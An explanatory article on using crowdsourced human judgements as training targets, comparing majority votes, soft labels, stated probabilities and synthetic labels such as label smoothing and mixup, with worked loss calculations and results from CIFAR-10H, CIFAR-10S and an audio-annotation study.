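# Crowd-Sourced Human Judgements as Training Targets: Reliability and Participant Variation

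## Crowd labels, soft labels and synthetic labels

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that come with answers, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a comment with the verdict "offensive". Each answer is called a label, and it is also the training target because training pushes the model towards it. Some labels come from experts or instruments. Many come from crowdsourcing, in which researchers ask many people online the same question, usually for a small payment, and combine their answers. A person who labels or rates items in this way is an annotator. Synthetic labels come from a formula or another model instead of a person, and are usually much cheaper. Whether human answers are worth the extra money depends on how researchers collect them, what they do when people disagree, and what the label should record.

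### From a question on a screen to a set of votes

Crowd labelling starts on a platform that connects researchers with paid annotators. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds, of whom 53 had used Prolific and 47 had used Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon has since shut Mechanical Turk down after 21 years. Its notice gave the date as 30 September 2026, as quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Many datasets still in use were labelled on Mechanical Turk.

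An annotator sees an item (a photograph, a sentence, a pair of chatbot answers) with a question and, usually, a fixed set of options. The question, the options and the screen together make up the elicitation. Several annotators judge each item. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a project on commonsense judgements about duration, used a fairly typical pipeline. It collected five answers per task, required at least five seconds on each, and admitted only annotators with an approval rate above 95%. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the researcher who posted a task decided whether to approve the work and pay for it. A high approval rate therefore means that few researchers rejected the annotator's earlier work, which is a rough proxy for accuracy.

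Researchers also plant attention checks, items with an obvious answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three among every 30 posts, each telling participants which label to select, and dropped the answers of anyone who failed two. The platform's policy is similar. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* allows researchers to reject a participant only after two failures in a study of five minutes or longer.

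Attention checks miss many unreliable respondents. In a study of 62,639 survey respondents, Pew Research Center found that 84% of those it had identified as giving bogus answers still passed. Pass rates can also be low among screened workers. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd annotators passed a simple, visible check, despite prior screening and a bonus for passing. Two language models passed the same check. A pass therefore shows little more than that a person or program read an instruction.

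Annotators may paste in a language model's answers, in which case synthetic labels enter the dataset as human ones. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in summer 2025 with about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk as likely users of a language model. The flags were based on copy-and-paste behaviour and self-reports, and they concern free-text answers. Annotators who only have to click "cat" or "dog" have less reason to paste anything. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67% of the flagged participants answered correctly, against 91% of the rest, while all the current chatbots tested got it right. That looks more like careless clicking than use of a model, though Xu and Malkin could not confirm this.

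### From votes to a target

Suppose ten annotators label a blurred photograph, and six choose "cat" and four choose "dog". Researchers can train on the majority label, the class that most annotators chose. As a target this is (1, 0), a hard label, with all the probability on one class. They can also train on the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each class, which gives the soft label (0.6, 0.4). *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) defines a label for K classes as a list of K probabilities, with a hard label as the special case that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Researchers can also get soft labels by asking each annotator for probabilities directly, so that even one person can express doubt.

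*Deep learning from the crowd* (Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez, 2026) lists two other options: dropping or down-weighting items on which annotators disagree, and combining hard labels with soft ones. Some researchers fit a statistical model of each annotator's reliability and weight the votes accordingly.

A synthetic label can look the same as any of these. If a program blends a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog in the proportion 60 to 40, a formula can assign the target (0.6, 0.4) without anybody looking at the result. A language model can produce labels too; *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* uses answers from four such models alongside those of its human annotators. Training uses only the numbers, so a target from ten people has the same effect on the model as an identical target from a formula. Human labels therefore have an advantage only where their numbers differ from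 the synthetic ones and are better.

Label smoothing is the simplest synthetic alternative to the crowd's soft labels. It takes a fixed amount of probability from the chosen class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With an amount of 0.1 and two classes, every photograph with the majority label "cat" gets the label (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0), whether the vote was 6 to 4 or unanimous. This makes smoothing a useful control. If it works as well as the crowd's soft labels, the gain came from softening the labels in general, and the annotators' disagreement about particular items added nothing.

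### The loss on a split vote

Training lowers a number, the loss. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

where p is the target, q is the model's prediction and the sum runs over the classes. Here it is for the blurred photograph, with one confident prediction and one that matches the vote.

| Prediction (cat, dog) | Loss against the majority label (1, 0) | Loss against the soft label (0.6, 0.4) |
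|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 | −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.984 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −ln 0.6 = 0.511 | −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 |

The confident prediction does much better than the other against the majority label, but clearly worse against the soft label. The two labels also move the model's raw score for "cat" in opposite directions during training. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw score for a class is the prediction minus the target (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026, *Same Target, Different Basins*). At the confident prediction, the slope for "cat" is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 with the majority label, so the next training step raises the score. With the soft label it is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so the step lowers the score.

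Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also prove that the soft-label loss equals the average hard-label loss over the votes. In the example, six votes have a loss of 0.105 each and four have a loss of 2.303 each, so the average is 0.984, as in the table. A model can therefore train on one randomly drawn vote per photograph and still, on average, move toward the soft label, but it has to draw new votes as training proceeds. In their experiment on 10,000 small photographs, drawing a new vote on every pass through the data gave a loss of 0.503 on unseen photographs, measured against the full label distributions, compared with 0.669 when each draw was kept for 50 passes.

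### Measuring spread, distance and agreement

Entropy measures how spread out a label distribution is, and equals the cross-entropy of the distribution with itself. With two classes, it ranges from zero for a unanimous vote to 0.693 for an even split. The 6 to 4 vote has an entropy of 0.673, which is the lowest soft-label loss any prediction can reach on the blurred photograph. KL divergence subtracts the entropy from the cross-entropy, leaving only how far the model's prediction is from the annotators' vote. It is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311 for the confident prediction and zero for the one that matches the vote.

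Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives 90% confidence on each of 100 photographs and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration error averages such gaps over the levels of confidence. In the photograph experiment, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured a calibration error of 0.019 after training on soft labels, 0.070 with majority labels and 0.060 with label smoothing, so smoothing gave only a small part of the improvement that soft labels did. Measuring calibration requires a reference answer, which on a contested item may just be the majority label.

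Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement across a whole dataset. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that random pairing of the same labels would produce, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Two annotators who label ten photographs and agree on eight have a raw agreement of 80%, but their alpha depends on how common each class is. If half of their 20 labels are "cat", random pairs would disagree 53% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53 = 0.62. If only two of the labels are "cat", random pairs would disagree 19% of the time, and alpha is −0.06. Low alphas are therefore common where one class is rare, and do not necessarily mean that the annotators were bad.

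Researchers can also artificially raise alpha by removing annotators. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* treats 0.6 as substantial agreement. For each batch, the procedure deletes all the answers of the annotator with the lowest estimated competence, recomputes alpha, and repeats until it reaches 0.6. This removes careless annotators, but it may equally remove a careful one who reads the items differently from everyone else. The final alpha describes only the annotators who remain.

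### Why annotators disagree

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, as when an annotator misclicks, gets tired or rushes to get paid. Slips are not rare. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

The item itself may be ambiguous. A photograph can be too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could grammatically describe either the bird or the cage.

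How the question is asked also affects the answers. Xu and Jurgens collect evidence that vague guidelines make answers less consistent, that fine-grained rating scales produce more variation than a two-way choice, and that the order of items shifts responses. Adding a "can't tell" button would probably take votes from both "cat" and "dog", even though the photograph is the same.

Finally, people may really differ. One annotator might find "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time she reads it, while another never does. Researchers call this human label variation. It need not involve error, and many also use the term for disagreement caused by real ambiguity in the item. Such variation may account for most of the disagreement in some datasets. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of ratings of chatbot answers, in which over 30% of the examples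 contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

If an item has only one vote, for "dog", the dataset cannot show whether the annotator misclicked, guessed at a blurred shape, was influenced by the answer options or firmly believed it was a dog. Ten votes from ten people can reveal a split but not its cause, and they measure its size only roughly, since the standard error on a 60% share is about 15 percentage points. Finding the cause requires a different design. Asking the same people again exposes slips, because people tend to repeat answers they firmly believe. Having the same people label many of the same items makes it possible to distinguish hard items from strict annotators. Giving random halves of the crowd different wordings isolates the effect of the question.

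Chew and colleagues turn most of this into a statistical model, with separate terms for an item's difficulty, an annotator's stable tendencies, momentary lapses and each annotator's own reading of the item. They warn that these terms are hard to separate when there are few annotators or repeats, and they leave the effects of the question to future work. To test the model, they had four annotators judge, for 500 sentence pairs, whether the second sentence follows from the first. Two months later the same annotators reviewed all the labels, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, items varied more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only labels that an annotator later rejected as their own mistake, annotators varied more than items did (1.19 and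 0.05). Four people are too few to give a firm estimate of how annotators vary, but whether the model attributed more variation to items or to annotators depended heavily on what counted as the correct answer.

### Fact, perception and value

Machine-learning researchers call the correct answer "ground truth", and they use the phrase for at least three different things.

Some labels record facts that do not depend on what annotators think, such as whether a galaxy is a spiral, so even a unanimous crowd can be wrong. In Galaxy Zoo 1, where nearly 100,000 volunteers gave an average of 38 labels per image, small, faint or distant spirals tended to look elliptical because their arms were not visible. More votes would not have corrected this error. Sucar and colleagues report that the project team corrected the proportions statistically, using each galaxy's size, luminosity and distance. When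 a question has a single right answer, a soft label such as (0.6, 0.4) expresses uncertainty about that answer and could be replaced by a hard label given better evidence.

A label may instead record what people perceive, such as which digit a scrawl looks like or how similar two pictures seem. The ground truth is then the distribution of answers from a given population shown the item in a given way. If six people see a cat in a blurred photo of a dog, they are not wrong about how the photo looks, even though the photographer may know it was a dog. Careless answers still corrupt such a label, and so does removing people because their answers are in the minority.

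A label may also record what people value, as when annotators decide whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better. Chew and colleagues treat each annotator as having their own true label in such tasks, though an annotator can still give the wrong one by misreading the comment or clicking the wrong button. A single training target has to combine these individual truths, so somebody has to decide whose judgements to include and how much weight to give them. For chatbot ratings, that decision depends on the role the developer wants annotators to play. If 60% of one group and 40% of another find a comment offensive, the majority label depends on which group is asked, even if no annotator has made a mistake.

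## Photographs labelled by fifty annotators or by six

Much of the evidence on training with crowd disagreement comes from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers. It contains 60,000 blurry colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each labelled as one of ten things: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. In 2019 researchers at Princeton released CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human votes on each of the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. In 2022 researchers in Cambridge released CIFAR-10S, for which about six people per picture stated probabilities instead of voting. The two datasets provide evidence on whether human soft labels work better than synthetic ones, and on whether it is better to ask many people a quick question or a few people a slow one.

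### Fifty-one votes on each picture

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 200 pictures, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels arranged around the picture. Participants were asked to be fast and accurate but had no time limit. Every 20 trials an obvious picture served as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. A session took 15 minutes on average and paid $1.50.

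The researchers wanted low-resolution images because a few dozen votes on a sharp photograph of a dog would show almost no disagreement. Even with thumbnails, most of the disagreement falls on about 30% of the pictures. Annotators saw the thumbnails enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, so their votes reflect how the enlarged images look to people. The photographed object was still either a cat or not a cat, and a sharper image would have settled most of the disagreements.

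The argument for training on the votes starts from new pictures. Write p(y|x) for the probability that a picture which looks like x belongs to class y. The loss to expect on such a picture is

−Σ p(y = c | x) ln q(c | x)

where q is the model's prediction and the sum runs over the classes c. A hard label is the right stand-in for p(y|x) only if p(y|x) is zero for every other class, and for a thumbnail that could be a cat or a dog it is not. Nobody can look up p(y|x) for a photograph. Peterson and colleagues therefore use the human label distribution as an estimate, expecting it to lie closer to the truth than a single 1 and nine zeros.

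Treating vote shares as probabilities assumes that annotators choose each label about as often as it is correct. Suppose 60% of thumbnails that look just like a given thumbnail show cats. If each annotator has a 60% chance of clicking "cat", the vote will come out near 60 to 40. If instead every annotator senses that "cat" is a bit more likely and clicks it, the vote is unanimous and the soft label is the same as the hard one.

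### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of neural network, once on the human soft labels and once on CIFAR-10's original labels. Only the 10,000 test pictures have human votes, so the researchers trained on 9,000 of those at a time and tested on the 50,000 pictures normally used for training. They also tested on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. In the least familiar set, ImageNet-Far, an ibex counts as a deer and a zebra as a horse. The results below are averages over the eight networks.

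| Test pictures | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, original labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy slightly and loss much more. The loss was measured against the test pictures' ordinary single labels, so the improvement did not come merely from a test that resembled the networks' training. It came mostly from the soft-label networks being much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

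The accuracy gain may not appear with a different method. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on features that a pre-trained vision model extracted from 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, sampled across levels of disagreement. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.596 to 0.406. Accuracy was 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority labels, with no detectable difference over ten runs.

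The baselines differ too. The 2019 experiment compared soft labels with the original CIFAR-10 labels, which the annotators sometimes contradict, so some of the gain could have come from corrected labels. Corrected labels probably don't explain all of it, since Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained networks from scratch on the same pictures and got 86.9% accuracy with soft labels against 85.7% with majority labels. Soft labels plausibly raise accuracy by about a percentage point when a network has to learn everything from a few thousand pictures, but not when it starts with good features. They improved the networks' predicted probabilities in all three experiments.

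Networks trained on hard labels pick up some of this information, but not much. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels and compared them with the CIFAR-10H votes. All eight networks chose the same class on 83.5% of the pictures, while the annotators were unanimous on only 35.7%. On 50.4% of the pictures, the networks agreed but the annotators did not. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because 51 annotators have many more chances to break unanimity than eight networks. If each annotator misclicked 1% of the time, about 40% of clear pictures would have at least one stray vote.

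The correlations from the same experiment are a fairer measure. Across pictures, the rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and the entropy of the human vote was between 0.24 and 0.35. In a separate experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on soft labels raised a similar correlation from 0.35 to 0.49. So a model trained on the votes learns something about where people disagree, though it still misses much of the disagreement.

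### Cheaper soft labels

Any soft label discourages overconfidence, so Peterson and colleagues also compared the votes with other soft labels. One alternative was mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels by formula. Another gave every picture in a class the same soft label, so each cat picture was labelled with the pooled votes for all cat pictures. They fine-tuned networks already trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, using the other 10,000. The table gives the loss for two of the eight networks, VGG and DenseNet, first against the votes on held-out pictures and then against ordinary labels on 2,000 newly gathered pictures of the same ten classes.

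| Fine-tuning target | VGG, held-out votes | VGG, new pictures | DenseNet, held-out votes | DenseNet, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| One soft label per class | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| One soft label per picture | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The soft label for each picture did best in every column, which supports the claim that the votes contain more than generic softness. On the new pictures, however, ten class-level labels were enough to give VGG 0.11 of its total improvement of 0.13, and DenseNet 0.09 of 0.11. Most of the benefit there came from knowing that people confuse cats with dogs more than with trucks, which far fewer votes could have established. The votes on individual pictures mattered more for predicting how people would vote on other pictures.

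The researchers also averaged the predictions of all eight networks before any fine-tuning, since disagreement between networks might substitute for disagreement between people. The average had a loss of 0.41 against the votes, which was better than any single network but worse than the networks fine-tuned on votes. The comparison with the fine-tuned networks is somewhat unfair, because they had also seen the extra 9,000 pictures.

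The 2019 controls did not include label smoothing. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh later included it, and found a loss against the full label distributions of 0.728 with majority labels, 0.626 with smoothing, 0.553 with mixup and 0.510 with the crowd's soft labels. Mixup had the best accuracy of the four, 88.2%, so it might serve better than half a million human judgements for someone who only wants the right class on small photographs.

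### Attacks on the trained networks

An adversarial attack changes a picture's pixels in the direction that most increases the model's loss, usually by too little for a person to notice. Peterson and colleagues expected human labels to help against such attacks, because the votes contain information about which classes look alike. After a one-step attack, the networks fine-tuned on votes had roughly half the loss of those fine-tuned on hard labels. Accuracy improved for five of the eight networks, most clearly for ResNet preact (from 17% to 29%), and fell slightly for two.

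That result supports human labels less than it seems to. When the researchers repeated the attack in many small steps, accuracy fell to 0% with hard labels and 1% with human ones, though the soft-label networks were less confident in their wrong answers. Synthetic soft labels can also reduce that confidence. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, which introduced CIFAR-10S, compares human labels with one synthetic method, label smoothing. On held-out CIFAR-10H pictures, the loss after the one-step attack was 7.0 with smoothing, 8.6 with CIFAR-10H labels and 8.4 with CIFAR-10S labels. On 100 harder pictures, scored against CIFAR-10S labels, smoothing had the highest loss (9.4, against 8.3 and 8.4). All these figures have large uncertainties and give no clear reason to pay annotators to improve robustness.

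### Doubt that a vote cannot show

Suppose every annotator is 51% sure that a thumbnail shows a truck and 49% sure that it shows an automobile. If each can pick only one label, they all pick "truck". The soft label computed from their votes is (1, 0), with zero entropy, although no one was confident. If they could state their probabilities instead, the average would be (0.51, 0.49), with an entropy of 0.693. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* uses this example to argue that votes capture disagreement between people but lose each person's own uncertainty. Real votes lose somewhat less, because people waver and some will pick "automobile", but adding voters would not fix the problem if they all lean the same way.

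For CIFAR-10S, 248 people on Prolific filled in a longer form. It asked for three things:

1. the most probable class, with a probability from 0 to 100;
2. optionally, the second most probable class, also with a probability;
3. every class that the picture definitely does not show.

The form stopped at two classes because about 77% of the CIFAR-10H pictures have votes on no more than two.

The answers rarely make a complete label by themselves. Take an annotator who enters 70 for "truck" and 20 for "automobile", which leaves 10 points over. The simpler rule spreads them over the eight other classes, 1.25 points each. CIFAR-10S itself uses the third answer and spreads them only over classes that the annotator did not rule out. If those were "airplane" and "ship", each gets 5 points. Sometimes an annotator's entries already add up to 100 while some other classes remain open. The researchers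 took this to mean that the annotator thought those classes possible, and reserved a small share of probability for them. They chose the amount, 0.1, by testing several values on separate data. Finally they scaled each person's label to add up to 1 and averaged the labels for each picture:

P(class k) = (1/M) Σ pₖᵐ

Here M is the number of annotators and pₖᵐ is the probability that annotator m assigns to class k. The CIFAR-10H label is the special case in which every pₖᵐ is 0 or 1.

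The form also asked annotators to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" would respond. Earlier research had found that thinking about other people makes answers more representative, but this instruction also makes the numbers harder to interpret, because 70 for "truck" could mean "I am 70% sure" or "70 of the 100 would choose truck". The two meanings differ most in the case that motivated the form. An annotator who is 51% sure of "truck" and correctly expects everyone else to lean the same way and choose it should enter 51 as a belief but 100 as a forecast.

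The researchers removed anyone who made any one of three errors more than twice: entering a probability outside 0 to 100, marking their own first or second choice as impossible, or omitting the probability of their first choice. They also removed anyone who made such an error only once but matched the original CIFAR-10 labels less than 75% of the time. They removed nobody for low accuracy alone, because the original labels can be wrong and they wanted to keep unusual perceptions. The remaining annotators' first choices matched the original label 84% of the time, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H. The more lenient removal rule may explain some of this gap, but the pictures were also harder, since 886 of the 1,000 in the dataset were those on which the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed most.

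Each participant saw two pictures twice, which gives a small check on slips. About 7% of people changed their first choice on the second showing. Among the others, the stated probability moved by 6 points on average. Their answers were fairly stable, though both showings came within one sitting of 27 pictures.

### Six annotators against 51

The CIFAR-10S researchers compared the two kinds of label by training three types of network on 7,000 pictures. They varied the labels on 900 of these, nearly all ambiguous, and kept the original hard labels for the rest. The table gives results on 3,000 other pictures, scored against CIFAR-10H votes, with 95% confidence intervals for the loss.

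| Labels on the 900 pictures | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 2.026 ± 0.18 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for all ten classes | 1.599 ± 0.13 | 0.203 |
| About 51 votes per picture | 1.325 ± 0.07 | 0.201 |
| Six stated distributions per picture | 1.369 ± 0.07 | 0.203 |

Labels from six people who stated probabilities did about as well as labels from 51 people who voted, with overlapping intervals. The two were also nearly tied when scored against CIFAR-10S labels instead.

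The label in the second row gives all ten classes equal probability and so contains no information about the picture, yet it produced about 60% of the loss improvement that 51 votes did, and practically all of the improvement in calibration. On pictures this ambiguous, much of the benefit came from no longer training the network to give a confident answer. Annotators still contributed, because the researchers used the CIFAR-10H votes to find the ambiguous pictures. Giving this label to 900 randomly chosen pictures, most of them clear, would probably do harm.

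Although the forms need fewer annotators per picture, they take more time in total. A CIFAR-10S form took a median of 32 seconds per picture, while a CIFAR-10H vote on the same pictures took about 1.8 seconds, so six forms take 192 seconds and 51 votes take about 92. The costs are close. At the rates each project paid, a full set of labels for one picture cost roughly 43 cents with forms and 38 cents with votes. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* acknowledges that the advantage of forms is unclear once time is taken into account.

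A shorter form might work about as well. When the researchers kept only the two most probable classes from each answer and split the probability evenly between them, the loss was 1.300, compared with 1.281 for the full form in the same test. This difference is well within the uncertainty, so having people type probabilities may not have been worth the extra effort. The researchers estimate that six people would need 77 seconds to fill in the shorter form, assuming that every entry takes equally long.

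Stated probabilities make more sense when annotators are scarce, as they are in medicine. One annotator's stated probabilities still give a soft label, whereas a single vote gives only a hard one. With one annotator per picture, the CIFAR-10S labels gave lower calibration error (0.38 against 0.45, scored on CIFAR-10S labels) and a clearly lower loss after an adversarial attack. However, the form used to collect the probabilities relies on annotators ruling out impossible classes, which is feasible with ten classes but not with a thousand.

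### Confidence about a ten-second recording

Voting on a thumbnail takes under two seconds, so any extra question multiplies the time needed, but a sound recording takes at least as long to judge as it takes to play. In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) asked 300 people on Mechanical Turk to listen for a jackhammer in ten-second street recordings. The researchers had mixed the recordings by computer from separate sounds, so they knew the right answers, whereas the CIFAR experiments could only approximate them with other labels. To make the task hard, they put drilling or an idling engine into every recording that contained a jackhammer.

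Each person judged 20 recordings using one of three forms, and ten people judged each recording with each form. On one form, they answered only "yes" or "no". Another added a slider for confidence, from 50% to 100%. The third measured confidence through bets. After answering, the annotator chose five times between winning a bonus if their answer was right and entering a lottery for it, with the lottery's chance of winning rising from 50% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. Someone who backed their own answer against the 50% and 60% lotteries but preferred the 70% lottery must be between 60% and 70% sure, so the researchers recorded 65%. If that person had answered "no", the soft label for "jackhammer" was 0.35.

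Asking about confidence improved the yes-or-no answers. Individual annotators were significantly more accurate with the slider (p = 0.008) and with the bets (p = 0.022) than with the plain question. The extra step may have made people reconsider, and both forms let them change their answer at that point, but the software did not record any changes. Pooling the stated probabilities also gave better labels than pooling the yes-or-no answers from the same form, at every crowd size from one to ten. The bets gave worse labels than the slider with small crowds but better labels with larger ones.

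Asking for confidence took little extra time. The median session took 6.5 minutes with the plain question, 7.2 with bets and 7.7 with the slider. Méndez Méndez and colleagues estimate that 10% more annotation time improved the yes-or-no labels as much as a second annotator would, at a tenth of that annotator's cost. But the timing data are weak. The software failed to record times for the two confidence forms, so the researchers later timed 20 new people on each. The mean session was also shorter with bets (6.6 minutes) than with the plain question (8.4). The researchers trained no model on the labels, so any benefit for training is untested.

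Together with the photograph results, this result suggests a rule of thumb that each annotator should give more information when looking or listening takes up most of the time, and that more annotators should be used when it does not. Even when it makes sense to ask each annotator for more, probabilities may not be the best thing to ask for. Méndez Méndez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on facial expressions by Chung and colleagues in which letting people tick several plausible labels worked better than asking them for probabilities, though the difference faded as the number of annotators increased.

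### Training on one vote at a time

A researcher can average a picture's votes into a soft label or give the network one vote per picture on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared these two methods on CIFAR-10H. In one version of the single-vote method, the network received a newly drawn random vote on each pass. In another, it went through all of a picture's votes in a fixed, shuffled order and then started again.

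Training on a single random vote gives the same expected loss as training on the soft label, because the vote picks each class with the probability the soft label gives it. The slopes used to update the model also agree on average. With a 6 to 4 vote for "cat" and a predicted probability of 0.9 for "cat", a "cat" vote gives the "cat" score a slope of −0.1 and a "dog" vote gives it +0.9. The weighted average is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = +0.3, the same as the slope from the soft label. Single votes only add noise around that average, mostly on pictures where people disagree, with none where they are unanimous.

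With all the votes available, the methods performed almost equally. Loss on unseen pictures was 0.505 with random votes and 0.510 with soft labels, and accuracy was 87.0% and 86.9%, respectively. Peterson and colleagues found similar results in 2019. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then simulated a smaller crowd by drawing between 5 and 50 votes per picture from the full distributions.

| Votes per picture | Loss, soft label | Loss, fresh random vote | Loss, votes in fixed order |
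|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better in every row, probably because constant switching between labels makes it harder for the network to fit the quirks of a small sample of votes. The advantage was larger on pictures where the small sample was further from the full vote, which fits this explanation. Single votes cannot have supplied a better target, because both methods aim at the same small sample. The switching does not need to be random, since a fixed order worked as well.

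The effect is modest and the evidence for it is limited. Each cell averages only five runs, and no single comparison is significant after correcting for the number of tests. The soft-label loss is also worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should give a better target, so chance differences between runs are about as large as the effect. The CIFAR-10S study provides some independent support. Drawing one annotator's label at a time also lowered the loss there, from 1.325 to 1.293 with CIFAR-10H votes and from 1.369 to 1.281 with stated probabilities.

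In another control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the label distributions between pictures, so each picture had another picture's votes but the dataset kept the same overall amount of disagreement. Accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 10% for guessing. The loss was 2.297, almost exactly that of a model that gives every class a probability of 10% (ln 10 = 2.303). Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model is useful. This one had a calibration error of only 0.029, half that of label smoothing, because it was barely more than 10% sure of any answer and was right 12% of the time.

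The collapse in accuracy is less informative than it seems, because shuffling also gives most cats the label of something else. A better test would keep each picture's majority class and shuffle only the disagreement between pictures of the same class, so that cats swap with cats and dogs with dogs. The closest existing test is the 2019 one that used a single soft label per class. Compared with that label, the votes on individual pictures lowered the loss on new pictures by only a further 0.02 for VGG and DenseNet.

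## Blended images: people's labels against the formula's

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's networks were more accurate with mixup than with the CIFAR-10H votes, and mixup needs no annotators. It creates extra training pictures by blending pairs of existing ones, and a formula sets the label for each blend. Because researchers know what went into each blend, they can ask people what it looks like, compare the answers with the formula's label, and train networks on either.

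### How mixup labels a blend

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced the method. It takes two pictures, xᵢ and xⱼ, with their labels, yᵢ and yⱼ, and computes

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is a proportion between 0 and 1. Suppose xᵢ shows a cat, xⱼ shows a dog and λ is 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture gets 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The same arithmetic on the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.7, 0.3). The blend looks like a double exposure in which the dog is fainter. The program draws new pairs and new proportions throughout training, so the network rarely sees the same blend twice.

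Mixup adds almost no computing time. On CIFAR-10 it cut one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% and another's from 3.8% to 2.7%. It also limits the damage from wrong labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the training labels at random, the final error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with mixup.

The argument for the formula is that the network's predictions should change steadily between one training picture and another, and a straight line is the simplest way for them to do so. This says little about how blends look. Nobody will give the finished network a blend to classify, so a blend's label is useful if it improves predictions on ordinary photographs, even if it describes the blend poorly.

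The choice of label affects those predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10. The error was 5.53% with ordinary training and 5.17% with blended pictures that kept the hard label of whichever picture contributed more. Smoothing the labels of the blended pictures by a fixed amount reduced the error to 4.98% at best, and full mixup reduced it to 4.24%. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that blending the pictures without blending the labels did not improve calibration. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) accordingly describes mixup as having the effect of label smoothing, with the amount of smoothing varying from example to example.

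### Separating the label from the recipe

In mixup, λ sets both how much of each picture goes into the blend and how much probability each class gets in the label. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) uses separate proportions for the image and the label. A blend that is 70% cat can then have a label that is 85% cat, and people can judge which label proportion fits the picture.

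There are reasons to doubt the straight line even without asking anyone. Imagine that the pictures of each class scatter around a typical picture in a bell-shaped cloud with spread s, and that the typical cat and the typical dog lie a distance d apart. If both classes are equally common, the probability that a blend of the two typical pictures belongs to the cat class is

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(λ − ½))), with k = d²/s²

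which is an S-shaped curve. When d is three times s, a 70/30 blend has an 86% probability of being a cat. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, tested S-shaped labels of this kind against straight-line labels on 160 small tabular datasets. Accuracy was higher with the S-shape on 87 of them, the same on 23 and lower on 50. An earlier paper, *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (2019), had already allowed the label proportion to be any function of the image proportion.

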